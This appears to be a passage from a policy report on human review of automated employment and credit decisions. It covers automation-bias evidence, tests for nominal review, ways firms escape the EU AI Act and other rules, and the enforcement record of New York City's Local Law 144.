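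The EU's Platform Work Directive uses more direct wording for the most serious decisions, requiring a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. It also requires platforms to give overseers the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and protects overseers from dismissal for doing so. Workers can ask for a review and must get a reasoned written reply within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. A manager who clicks through a list could still count as a human being taking the decisions, so the rules on authority and reasons matter more than that requirement because they give a court something to check.

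### Whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

All these rules assume that a competent person who looks at a case will notice when the software is wrong. Experiments give mixed support for this at best. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The inexperienced radiologists got about 80% of cases right when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced ones fell from 82% to about 46%. Even with the images in front of them and the training to read them, they often followed the wrong suggestion. The World Economic Forum article cites a similar result from flight simulators, where pilots made errors in around 55% of the scenarios in which they could have caught a fault by checking information in the cockpit.

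More accurate software may make this worse. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) gave 181 recruiters AI help in assessing job applications. Recruiters with the more accurate AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the weaker AI, apparently because they made less effort. Assessing applications is closer to the call centre's work than reading mammograms is, but neither experiment involved dismissals, where there may be no agreed right answer.

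The broadest evidence is a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a small margin (0.23 standard deviations). Wilson and colleagues emphasise that the losses were in decision tasks, and that the combination lost accuracy where the AI was better than the people but gained accuracy where the people were better. These figures do not measure how many AI errors reviewers catch, because a reviewer can catch several errors and still lower overall accuracy by overturning more correct outputs.

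Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, used earlier evidence of this kind to argue against oversight rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require of them. He argues that the policies then do harm because they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted by Wilson and colleagues). An agency can justify adopting a poor algorithm by saying that a person will check it, then blame that person when it goes wrong. Green wrote about government, but the argument applies just as well to a company that buys an unreliable scoring tool and points to its managers whenever an agent complains. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show that its form of oversight works before relying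 on it.

The main reply is that firms have rarely tried to design review well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept much of the diagnosis. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention after approving many requests in a row, and anchoring, in which people agree with an AI more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. But they argue that developers and deployers can counter these effects by building pauses into the process, training reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotating them, and keeping them in practice at the underlying work. Their position paper is about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and it draws largely on research into older kinds of automation. For the call centre, the simplest safeguard of this kind would be to have the manager read the file and write down a provisional view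 before she sees the score.

Both sides can be right, since Green describes what usually happens and Mitchell and colleagues describe what could happen with more effort. Either way, the rule should require the firm to show that review works, rather than presume it does because a qualified person carried it out.

### A test an enforcer can run

If an enforcer can get the records, which is a separate problem, it can start with the time managers spent on review. If the company made 10,000 disciplinary decisions and its managers logged 400 hours of review, they spent an average of 2.4 minutes on each. An agent's average call lasts nine minutes, so they cannot normally have listened to one call in full. A very short review time is therefore strong evidence of nominal review, but a long one proves less, because a manager can leave a file open without reading it.

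The enforcer should also find out whether managers are really free to disagree with an output. The written policy may let them, but the software may require a page of reasons to reject it and only one click to approve it. A senior manager may routinely reverse their decisions, or their bonuses may depend on how quickly they clear the list. The enforcer will usually learn more by interviewing managers who have overturned an output, and checking what happened to them afterwards, than by reading the policy.

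The share of outputs that managers overturn looks like the most direct measure, but it is easy to misread. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer overturns, and f the share of correct outputs that she overturns by mistake. Her override rate is then

e × h + (1 − e) × f.

Suppose the software is wrong in 2% of cases, and a careful manager catches 70% of the errors and overturns 0.5% of the correct outputs. The table compares her with two nominal reviewers, and with herself after the company buys better software. All the numbers are assumptions, and each row covers 10,000 decisions.

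| Reviewer | Wrong outputs overturned | Correct outputs overturned | Override rate | Inserted errors caught, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful manager | 140 of 200 | 49 of 9,800 | 1.9% | 35 |
| Manager who approves everything | 0 of 200 | 0 of 9,800 | 0% | 0 |
| Manager who overturns 2% at random | 4 of 200 | 196 of 9,800 | 2.0% | 1 |
| Careful manager, software wrong in 0.2% of cases | 14 of 20 | 50 of 9,980 | 0.6% | 35 |

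The careful manager and the one who overturns cases at random have almost the same override rate. If the law set a minimum rate, a company could meet it by sparing every fiftieth agent on the list without reading any files. The careful manager's rate falls by two thirds when the software improves, although she works as before. If she handles only 100 cases a year with the better software, the chance that she overturns none of them is slightly above even. A low override rate therefore proves nothing by itself when the AI is usually right.

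The same problem affects the SCHUFA test. Banks that reject almost everyone with a poor score may be following the score without checking it, or they may have checked each application and found the score right. This may not matter under Article 22, because the judges asked how much influence the score had. An enforcer who wants to know whether reviewers are doing their job needs different evidence.

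The enforcer can estimate h directly by adding, or having an auditor add, cases to the managers' list in which the output is known to be wrong. For example, the software might have counted approved leave as absence or attributed one agent's complaints to another. Airport security agencies similarly project images of fictitious weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. Because the enforcer knows which outputs are wrong, the estimate does not depend on how accurate the software is.

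With 50 inserted errors and a pass mark of 25, a manager who catches 70% of errors would fail less than 0.1% of the time, and one who catches 30% would pass about 0.25% of the time. With ten errors and a pass mark of five, the better manager would fail about 5% of the time and the weaker one would pass about 15% of the time. A small test can therefore give a misleading result for an individual manager. Pooling results across all managers gives a better estimate for the company, but it can hide a few managers who approve everything.

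The test needs some safeguards. Somebody has to withdraw the false cases before the company acts on them, or an agent could lose her job because of the test. The enforcer must also look at the correct outputs that managers overturn, since a manager who rejects everything would catch all 50 errors. The company should know that tests happen but should not design them, because it could make the errors obvious or warn its managers. The test covers only errors that somebody thought of inserting. If customers give lower ratings to agents with foreign accents, each agent's file may look consistent, and only a comparison across many agents will reveal the problem.

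Review stops improving accuracy once the software makes few enough errors. In the table's first row, the careful manager removes 140 errors and adds 49. With the better software, she removes 14 and adds 50. The two effects balance when the software is wrong in about 0.7% of cases. Below that rate, her review makes the decisions less accurate overall, which fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people tend to worsen the performance of an AI that is better than they are. A legislator may still want the review, because wrongly dismissing someone is usually worse than wrongly keeping them, and because an employee may have a right to be heard by a person. The rule should then state those reasons, since a reviewer who never speaks to the employee does nothing for her right to be heard.

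### Putting the test into the rule

Such a rule could require an employer that uses an automated score in deciding whether to dismiss someone to have a person decide the case. That person would need the authority to keep the employee on, and would have to examine evidence that the software did not use, consider the employee's own account, and record reasons that refer to both. The employer would also have to be able to show, through tests with known errors, that its reviewers detect them.

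The rule applies to any dismissal in which the company used the score, so the company can't avoid it by calling the score a minor factor. Everyday warnings are exempt, which answers part of the business groups' objection. Requiring the reviewer to examine other evidence closes the gap in SB 947 that lets a manager confirm a score with the data that produced it. A second AI could write plausible reasons for the reviewer, so the duty to record reasons is only as effective as the deliberately inserted errors that test her review.

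The additional cost is small for a large company. Reviewing 50 inserted cases at 30 minutes each takes 25 hours, or $1,000 at the wage in the worked example, compared with $200,000 for the year's ordinary reviews. Designing the cases costs more, but an enforcer can reuse the patterns in many companies. For a business that dismisses five people a year, ten inserted errors for every real decision would be absurd. The rule could require only the evidence, the hearing and the reasons from such businesses, and the enforcer could interview the manager about the few files.

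## Closing escapes by relabelling the system or moving the decision abroad

The call-centre company escapes even a well-drafted review rule if its scoring software does not count as AI, if an exemption applies, or perhaps if the manager who reads the scores is in another country.

Yew and colleagues sort such moves under the EU AI Act by how much of the Act the firm escapes. A firm can leave the Act's scope, so none of it applies. It can qualify for an exemption, which removes some or all of the duties. Or it can stay covered but move its product, or itself, into a category with lighter duties. They inferred most of these routes from the Act's text and analogies with other fields, and no court had interpreted the Act when they wrote. Their taxonomy is therefore most useful as a checklist for drafters.

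### Three routes out of the AI Act

A firm can also try to leave the Act's scope by putting ordinary software on top of its AI, because the Act does not cover systems that only follow rules written by people. Suppose the call centre's AI listens to calls and rates each agent's politeness, and a formula from the personnel department then combines politeness, attendance and call length. The company could argue that the dismissal list comes from the formula, which is not AI. Yew and colleagues call this "reverse AI washing", because firms more often exaggerate how much AI they use. They recommend that EU lawmakers state that such combinations remain covered. The company's argument looks weak even without such a statement, since the politeness rating is an AI output and helps determine who loses their job.

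Vendors also try to influence which systems the law covers. Yew and colleagues report that Workday, which sells recruitment software, proposed AI policies covering only AI that is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. Workday could then argue that the policies don't cover software that merely collects signals about candidates. A drafter can block this argument with a lower threshold, such as the "materially influences" test in Colorado's act.

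The exemption for scientific research covers systems that firms develop and put into service solely for research. The call-centre company might describe its dismissal list as a pilot study of staff performance. That argument should fail once the company dismisses anyone because of the list, since research is then no longer the sole purpose. The Act's separate exemption for testing before a product's release excludes tests in real-world conditions. US patent law offers some reassurance, because several defendants who claimed its exemption for experiments while pursuing revenue lost. A legislator who wants certainty could end the research exemption as soon as a system's output affects a real person.

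An exemption for older systems may be more useful to vendors. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act covers a high-risk system released before the new start dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The test applies to each type and model. A vendor that releases scoring software in November 2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk duties until it redesigns the product, which gives it a reason to call every update minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A similar deadline for systems intended for private users would close the gap.

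A vendor can present a specialised product as a general one to place it in a less strictly regulated category. Yew and colleagues give the example of education, where a company might market its product as a general-purpose model that schools happen to use. A vendor could do the same with an assistant that managers use to rank their staff. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would prevent this by including high-risk uses in a system's intended purpose if the vendor presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. Forbidding personnel decisions in the terms of service would not be enough if the sales brochure shows a manager ranking employees. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed tools and warns that it may set a high bar for their vendors.

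The Act places most duties on vendors, which it calls "providers", so firms can also try to change their role. A vendor might describe the intended use so narrowly that customers who go beyond it take over its duties. A customer might adapt a model with written instructions instead of retraining it, and argue that this is not a "substantial modification". But under Article 25 a customer also takes on the vendor's duties if it gives a general tool a high-risk purpose, whatever technique it uses. If the call-centre company asks a general chatbot which agents to dismiss, it may owe the duties of both vendor and deployer. This rule keeps somebody responsible, though it is harsh on a company that doesn't know about it.

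As a precedent for changing category, Yew and colleagues cite a carmaker that imported vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats to turn them into light trucks. They name Chrysler, but the carmaker seems to have been Ford, which did this with its Transit Connect vans to avoid a higher import duty. A US appeals court ruled against Ford in 2019, and the company agreed in 2024 to pay $365 million. Ford had already saved money this way for years, so a firm may still profit even if the regulator eventually wins.

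### Vendors that classify their own systems

Annex III of the AI Act lists the high-risk uses, but Article 6(3) lets a vendor exempt a listed system that meets one of four conditions, on the theory that such a system does not materially influence the decision. The vendor makes this assessment itself, supervised by national authorities.

Adding a person to review a system's output does not change its risk class. The European Commission reasons that the system's purpose stays the same whoever does the review, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The person's role matters only as evidence that one of the four conditions applies, for instance that the software just prepares material for someone else to assess. The table applies this reading to software a call centre might use.

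| Condition | Software that could qualify | Software that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Files complaints by date and marks exact duplicates | Labels complaints as more or less useful for a dismissal |
| Improving completed human work | Flags contradictions in a manager's finished decision | Proposes a substantially different decision |
| Detecting departures from earlier decisions | Shows a manager, after she has decided, how similar cases ended | Replaces her decision without proper human review |
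| Preparatory task | Finds the relevant employment law | Recommends whether to dismiss an agent |

The company's scoring software also fails because it profiles people, and a system that does this is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, and the Commission gives performance at work as an example. Article 6(3) will therefore not exempt most systems that score or rank individuals.

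A vendor could still dispute what counts as an evaluation. Its software might only count absences and list every agent with more than ten. Under the draft guidelines, sorting people by simple characteristics such as age or height is not necessarily profiling, depending on the purpose. This list probably is profiling, because it is used to choose whom to dismiss. Lenders have more room to avoid the high-risk class. In one of the Commission's examples, a system scores the owner of an unincorporated small business using only business data, and the Commission concludes that it does not evaluate a natural person. A lender could thus leave the high-risk class by changing the data it uses, although the same person would go without the loan.

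The draft also covers vendors that divide a system into harmless-looking parts. One module might transcribe calls, another count apologies and a third sort agents by the count. If their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as one system, so an exemption for a single module doesn't help the vendor. The same applies to AI agents that carry out linked steps. Looking at the joint output is a better safeguard than listing forbidden designs, because vendors can always invent new ones.

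These guidelines are still a draft. The consultation closed in July 2026, and Legal 500 reports that the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November. Even the final version would not be binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what Article 6(3) means.

Until then, much depends on whether authorities can find the vendors that use the exemption. A vendor relying on Article 6(3) must document its assessment and register the system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement because, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, it considered the requirement excessively burdensome. The requirement was kept, however, as Digital Policy Alert describes registration as part of the provisional agreement of May 2026, and Legal 500 lists it among the current requirements. Authorities will therefore have a list of systems to check, and Article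 80 lets them fine a vendor that misclassified its system to circumvent the rules. But the list will not include vendors that deny their product has any use covered by Annex III. To find those vendors, authorities will have to read sales material and ask deployers what software they use.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives vendors more control over how AI built into products is classified. It narrows the definition of a "safety component", a status that can make a system high-risk. The definition depends on the purpose the vendor has determined, and it excludes systems that solely provide user assistance, convenience or automation. This gives vendors some reason to call a borderline function "assistance".

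### Clinical software and driver assistance

In 2016, the US Congress exempted medical software from regulation as a medical device if a clinician can review its recommendations. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and the clinician must be able to check the basis of a recommendation well enough that she does not rely primarily on it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price discuss this arrangement in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), which Yew and colleagues cite as a precedent for the human veneer. A vendor can earn the exemption by showing its software's reasons, as Congress intended, but a busy doctor may not read them.

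The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addressed part of this problem in 2022 guidance. The agency considered software for urgent decisions ineligible for the exemption, because the clinician has no time to review the basis of the recommendation. In January 2026 it relaxed its position on some software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 approach is useful for other limits on AI decisions because it depends on the conditions in which the reviewer works. There is less evidence that vendors abuse the exemption. Legal scholars have described the incentive, but it is hard to tell whether a vendor explains its software to avoid regulation or because doctors want to know.

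In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required for testing autonomous vehicles. Uber argued that the cars were not legally autonomous because an employee at the wheel monitored them. Within about a week, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registration of 16 cars. Uber sent its cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them, and obtained a California permit the following March. In 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee who was supposed to be watching the road was looking at her phone. Federal investigators listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests among the contributing factors.

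Tesla relied on an engineering scale that runs from level 0, no automation, to level 5, full automation. California's permit rules start at level 3, at which the car drives itself in some conditions without constant supervision. Tesla told the DMV that the system it sold as "Full Self-Driving" was level 2, because the driver had to supervise it at all times. The DMV accepted this at first, but said in January 2022 that it would reconsider. The classification had some basis, since drivers did have to supervise the car, but Tesla's marketing suggested that they did not.

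Regulators responded to the marketing and also made the label matter less. Since 2023, California has forbidden carmakers to market partial automation in ways that make people think the car is autonomous. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers, and Tesla avoided a suspension of its sales licence by changing its marketing. Federal regulators have required reports of certain crashes involving level 2 systems since 2021, so a carmaker cannot escape that duty by choosing level 2 over level 3. An employment law could similarly require basic records from any company that uses scoring software, and apply the disputed threshold only to the more expensive duty of review.

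### Deciding from another country

The AI Act applies to vendors that put a system on the EU market, no matter where they are established, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Article 2(1)(c) also covers vendors and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. One reason, given in Recital 22 of the Act's explanatory preamble, is to prevent circumvention, for example by a European firm that hires a foreign one to run a high-risk system and send back the results.

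Suppose the call-centre company employs agents in Dublin and managers in Toronto. The software runs on Canadian servers, a manager in Toronto reads the dismissal list, and only her decision reaches Dublin. Yew and colleagues suggest that such a firm could claim that it used the AI's output in Canada and that the Union received only a human decision. They acknowledge Recital 22 but think the manager's involvement makes it harder to argue that what the Union received was produced by an AI system.

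The claim has several weaknesses. Recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", and a list of Dublin agents to dismiss has no obvious use anywhere else. The Dublin employer is established in the Union and may itself be a deployer if the software is run in Toronto on its behalf. Article 22 of the GDPR also applies to an Irish employer wherever it processes the data. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score may itself count as the decision if the manager in Toronto draws strongly on it. Still, the Commission's position is that human involvement does not change a system's class, which does not settle where a firm uses the output. A legislator could remove the doubt by basing the law's reach on where the affected person lives or works.

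A US court took a similar approach in a case against Google. An Illinois law restricts how companies collect biometric identifiers, such as measurements of a face, and the plaintiffs accused Google of extracting them from photographs without consent. Google argued that the law did not apply because the conduct had taken place on remote servers. Yew and colleagues report that the district court refused to dismiss the case, emphasising that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

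The ruling only let the case continue, so it did not decide where the alleged violation took place. The same court later dismissed the federal case because the plaintiffs had not shown a concrete injury, and Google agreed in 2022 to pay $100 million to settle claims in an Illinois state court. The ruling's reasoning is still useful to drafters because Google can easily move its servers but not the people in the photographs.

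Even if the law clearly applies in Toronto, an Irish inspector has no power to inspect an office there. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring vendors outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it. For deployers, the simplest equivalent would be to require the Dublin employer to keep the manager's reasons and evidence in Ireland and answer for them.

### How firms and governments react to each other

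Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the contest over location as a game in which each player anticipates the next move. A government first decides whether to regulate. Firms then adapt to the rule or try to avoid it, for example by serving the market from abroad. The government can accept this or respond, perhaps by extending its law to foreign conduct that has effects at home. Firms that find the result too expensive can leave the market.

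A calculation makes the firm's choice clearer. All the numbers are assumptions. Suppose honest review for the Dublin agents costs the company €200,000 a year, while having managers in Toronto decide without it costs €60,000. If Ireland responds, the company must pay for honest review after all, plus a fine of €100,000. With r as the probability of a response, arbitrage costs on average

€60,000 + r × €300,000.

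Arbitrage is cheaper than compliance if r is below about 47%. When r is 20%, arbitrage costs €120,000 on average. If the Dublin operation earns only €100,000 a year before these costs, the company is better off closing it. So if firms expect the government to respond, it may rarely have to. But responding also costs the government money, and it may prefer to tolerate the arrangement if it fears losing the jobs.

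Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. If every country extends its own law to foreign systems, firms have fewer places to escape to but must follow many different laws. That pushes countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules, although competition over AI makes agreement harder.

### Relocation, withdrawal and compliance

The game does not show how often firms choose each option, and the evidence consists mostly of individual cases. Uber's move to Arizona is the clearest example of relocation, because it came within days of California's decision. *Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain* (Aguilar, 2026), a student essay, describes a case that does not involve decisions about people. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced protests over gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It expanded across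 the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators initially classed its turbines as "temporary mobile engines", exempt from standard permits. This sequence suggests, but does not establish, that xAI chose Southaven for its lighter rules.

A company can also choose its regulator without leaving the EU, because the authority in the country of its main European establishment usually leads GDPR cases. Lancieri and colleagues say technology companies have captured the Irish privacy regulator. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, but the Dutch authority fined it over its automated deactivations. A firm can evidently misjudge how lenient a regulator will be, or the regulator can become stricter.

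Lancieri and colleagues cite Google and Meta leaving China over censorship as examples of withdrawal. Google fits, but China blocked Facebook in 2009, so Meta is a poor example of a firm choosing to leave. They also report that Meta and Apple delayed or withheld AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Both companies have an interest in blaming regulation, and the delays may have other causes too.

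Firms sometimes comply more widely than the law requires. Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU made them compulsory, which Lancieri and colleagues give as an example of the "Brussels effect", by which European rules become global ones. They think this effect is unlikely for AI in the near future. It is especially unlikely for human review. Apple saves money by making a single version of its phone, but the call-centre company would save nothing by extending to Texas the human review of dismissals that Ireland requires in Dublin. A software vendor, however, may find it cheaper to build the same override functions and records into every copy of its product.

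Many deployers also can't easily relocate. A hospital has to be near its patients, and a landlord can't move a block of flats to another state. These firms can move only the decision, which doesn't help if the law applies where the affected person lives. Call centres are unusual because their jobs can move, so a company that gives up its local workforce can escape even a well-drafted law. Colorado's new act may eventually provide better evidence if researchers compare how many call-centre jobs leave the state with how many leave similar states without such a law.

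### Companies run by software

The law professors Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki consider whether a firm might remove people from the company altogether, rather than move a decision or a job as in the cases so far. Bayern's method uses the limited liability company, a flexible American form of business. A founder sets one up and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program determines. The founder then withdraws, leaving a company that can own property and sign contracts but has no human members.

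LoPucki argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that governments would find it hard to prevent this because they compete for company registrations. A company can usually register in one state and do business in another, and the law of the state where it is registered governs its internal affairs. If one state requires human control, founders can register elsewhere, and the strict state loses the fees. LoPucki worried particularly about criminal uses, since the threat of prison does not deter a program. A 2021 Wyoming law gives the idea some support by allowing certain companies to be "algorithmically managed".

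Matthew Scherer disputed Bayern's reading of company law in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019). Many statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, and it is uncertain whether a founder's agreement can override this. Courts may also refuse to let a founder use these statutes for a purpose their drafters never considered. In practice, the company would need a bank account, and banks must find out who controls their customers. A founder could get past this check by naming someone who never intervenes, much as an organisation might use a nominal reviewer for individual decisions.

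Where a company registers matters less for limits on AI decisions than LoPucki's argument might suggest. The state of registration governs matters such as who may vote and who may manage, but California's employment law applies to people who work in California wherever their employer is registered. A company run by software would therefore still need a human to corroborate a dismissal under SB 947. Enforcement would be harder if the company had no human managers to question and few assets in the state. California could address this by requiring every employer to name a resident answerable for dismissals, or to post a bond.

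### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Escape it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Effects-based jurisdiction: apply the law where the affected person lives or works | Foreign servers, foreign reviewers, registration elsewhere | Evidence and assets may be abroad |
| Anti-circumvention clause: disregard arrangements designed to escape the law | Split systems, software or human veneers | Authorities may have to prove the firm's purpose |
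| Independent classification: let someone other than the vendor decide the class | False claims to an exemption or lighter category | Cost, and a shortage of qualified assessors |
| Market-access conditions: require registration, a local representative and records | Unknown vendors, absent decision-makers | Some firms may withdraw |
| Shared standards: align the rules of several jurisdictions | Moving to a lighter regime | Slow, and participants may settle for weak rules |

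An anti-circumvention clause works best if it depends on what an arrangement does rather than why a company chose it. The call-centre company can always give another reason for having managers in Toronto, such as lower rents or longer opening hours. The Commission's treatment of split systems avoids this problem because an authority needs to show only that the modules together influence the decision. A broad clause about purpose can still cover designs that nobody foresaw, but honest firms will find it harder to predict how it applies.

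Yew and colleagues suggest that independent third parties, rather than vendors, carry out risk assessments. They also note the AI Act's caution that certifiers have limited experience. Assessing every system would be slow and expensive, and an assessor chosen and paid by the vendor may want to please it. Authorities could start by randomly checking the systems that vendors register under Article 6(3), since those vendors have admitted that their products have a listed use.

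Shared standards will take longer. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. These delays occurred even though the 27 countries involved already shared a law. Lancieri and colleagues note that competition authorities have aligned their merger rules more successfully, partly because a single jurisdiction can block an international merger at great cost to the companies. No country can stop a worldwide company's dismissals in the same way, so firms have less reason to press for common rules on them.

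Effects-based jurisdiction is the most important remedy for decisions about people, because the affected person is usually the hardest part of the arrangement for a firm to move. It should come with a condition that the local employer must meet before acting. For example, a company could keep its managers in Toronto, but the local employer in Dublin could not dismiss anyone until it held the reviewer's reasons and evidence in Ireland, where an inspector could ask for them.

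## Detecting decisions made without the required human

When the call-centre company dismisses an agent, she receives a letter with a manager's name on it. The letter reads the same whether the manager spent half an hour reviewing her calls or approved the whole list of dismissals in a minute. The company can find out which happened from the software's logs, the personnel files and the managers' calendars, but the agent and California's Labor Commissioner start with only the letter.

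SB 947 puts the burden of proof on the company only after someone shows that the company used software in the decision. The company has to tell the agent about the software only if it relied primarily on the software's output. A company that claims its managers used their own judgment will send no notice, and an agent who has never heard of the software is unlikely to show that the company used it.

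Researchers and auditors have looked hardest for violations of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires audits and notices rather than human review. Their experience is still relevant because the law doesn't cover a tool if human judgment plays a large enough part in the decision, and outsiders can't see how large that part is.

### New York City's Local Law 144

The city passed the law in late 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays. In the yearly audit, an independent auditor compares how candidates fare by sex, race and ethnicity, using an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which just meets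 the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US federal agencies have used to spot possible discrimination. If the tool only scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. According to the city's guidance, as summarised in Mondaq's *New York City Releases New Guidance*, the employer need not act on a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, gives the candidate a right to it.

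The law covers fewer tools than its wording suggests, because the department's rules make coverage depend on how much weight the employer gives the output. Two employers can therefore rent the same tool and have different duties. Research cited by Gerchick and colleagues examined the public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying shaped the definition. But the final rules also widened the definition by dropping a technical condition for counting as machine learning, according to an article in the National Law Review. Only employers have duties under the law, although most rent their tools from vendors, who hold much of the data an auditor needs.

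Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the top rate. They also note that the law does not define a violation. If each applicant counted as a separate violation, a large employer could owe far more.

### A search of 391 employers

The department keeps no central collection of audit reports, so anyone who wants to know how many employers comply must search each employer's website. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* named five companies whose results his publication had found through tips and its own searches. Wright and colleagues had found reports from 14 employers a month earlier.

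For a larger search, the researchers then listed employers that had hired recent Cornell University graduates or ranked among the country's top internship providers, removed those far from New York, and randomly sampled 391 of the rest. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students searched for each employer's audit report and notice as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked everything the students found, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

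The search produced 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether one was due. Wright and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion that almost every employer was breaking the law. They use the term **null compliance** for cases where nobody outside the firm can establish either compliance or a breach. The table lists their seven explanations for a missing document, what each would mean under the law, and what evidence could confirm it.

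| Explanation | Is it a breach? | Evidence that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No | A list of its hiring software |
| It uses a tool but does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool | The same list, and how recruiters use the output |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong | Records of how much weight the output gets |
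| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime | The dates on which it used the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses the tool | A copy from the auditor |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned | A test application |
| It has posted the documents where few people would look | Probably, because the law requires a clear and conspicuous place | A longer search |

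Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. Legislators may have hoped for that result, but the company's website would look the same if it were breaking the law. The study is also a limited measure of the city's employers because its sample leans towards professional jobs and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that arrive afterwards.

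Some employers seem to have hidden their audits. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed two ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues couldn't establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

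An employer has a motive to keep a bad result private, because publishing it gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit, which could cost more than the city's fines. A state amendment of December 2025 may strengthen this motive. According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the amendment expressly allows claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, even if nobody intended it. New York courts had largely accepted such claims already, so the change may be small.

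Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the documents. They collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage applications, but that figure doesn't show how many use a tool the law covers. Some employers or auditors posted each new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the evidence of what the tool had done the year before.

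The published reports are also less informative than they look. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data, they found that tools could often violate the four-fifths rule. Suppose that, in their example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advanced, and that another 40 applicants did not state their sex, 10 of whom advanced. If all 40 were women, 50 of 140 women advanced, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's falls from 0.8 to 0.71. Comparing groups at the median can also mislead, because an employer that interviews only the top tenth of candidates learns little from the share of women in the top half.

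### The Comptroller's audit

A government agency can demand records that students cannot, so the department should have been able to learn more. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff tested the complaints line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.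 Better telephone staff would have solved only part of the problem, because applicants rarely know that a tool has rejected them.

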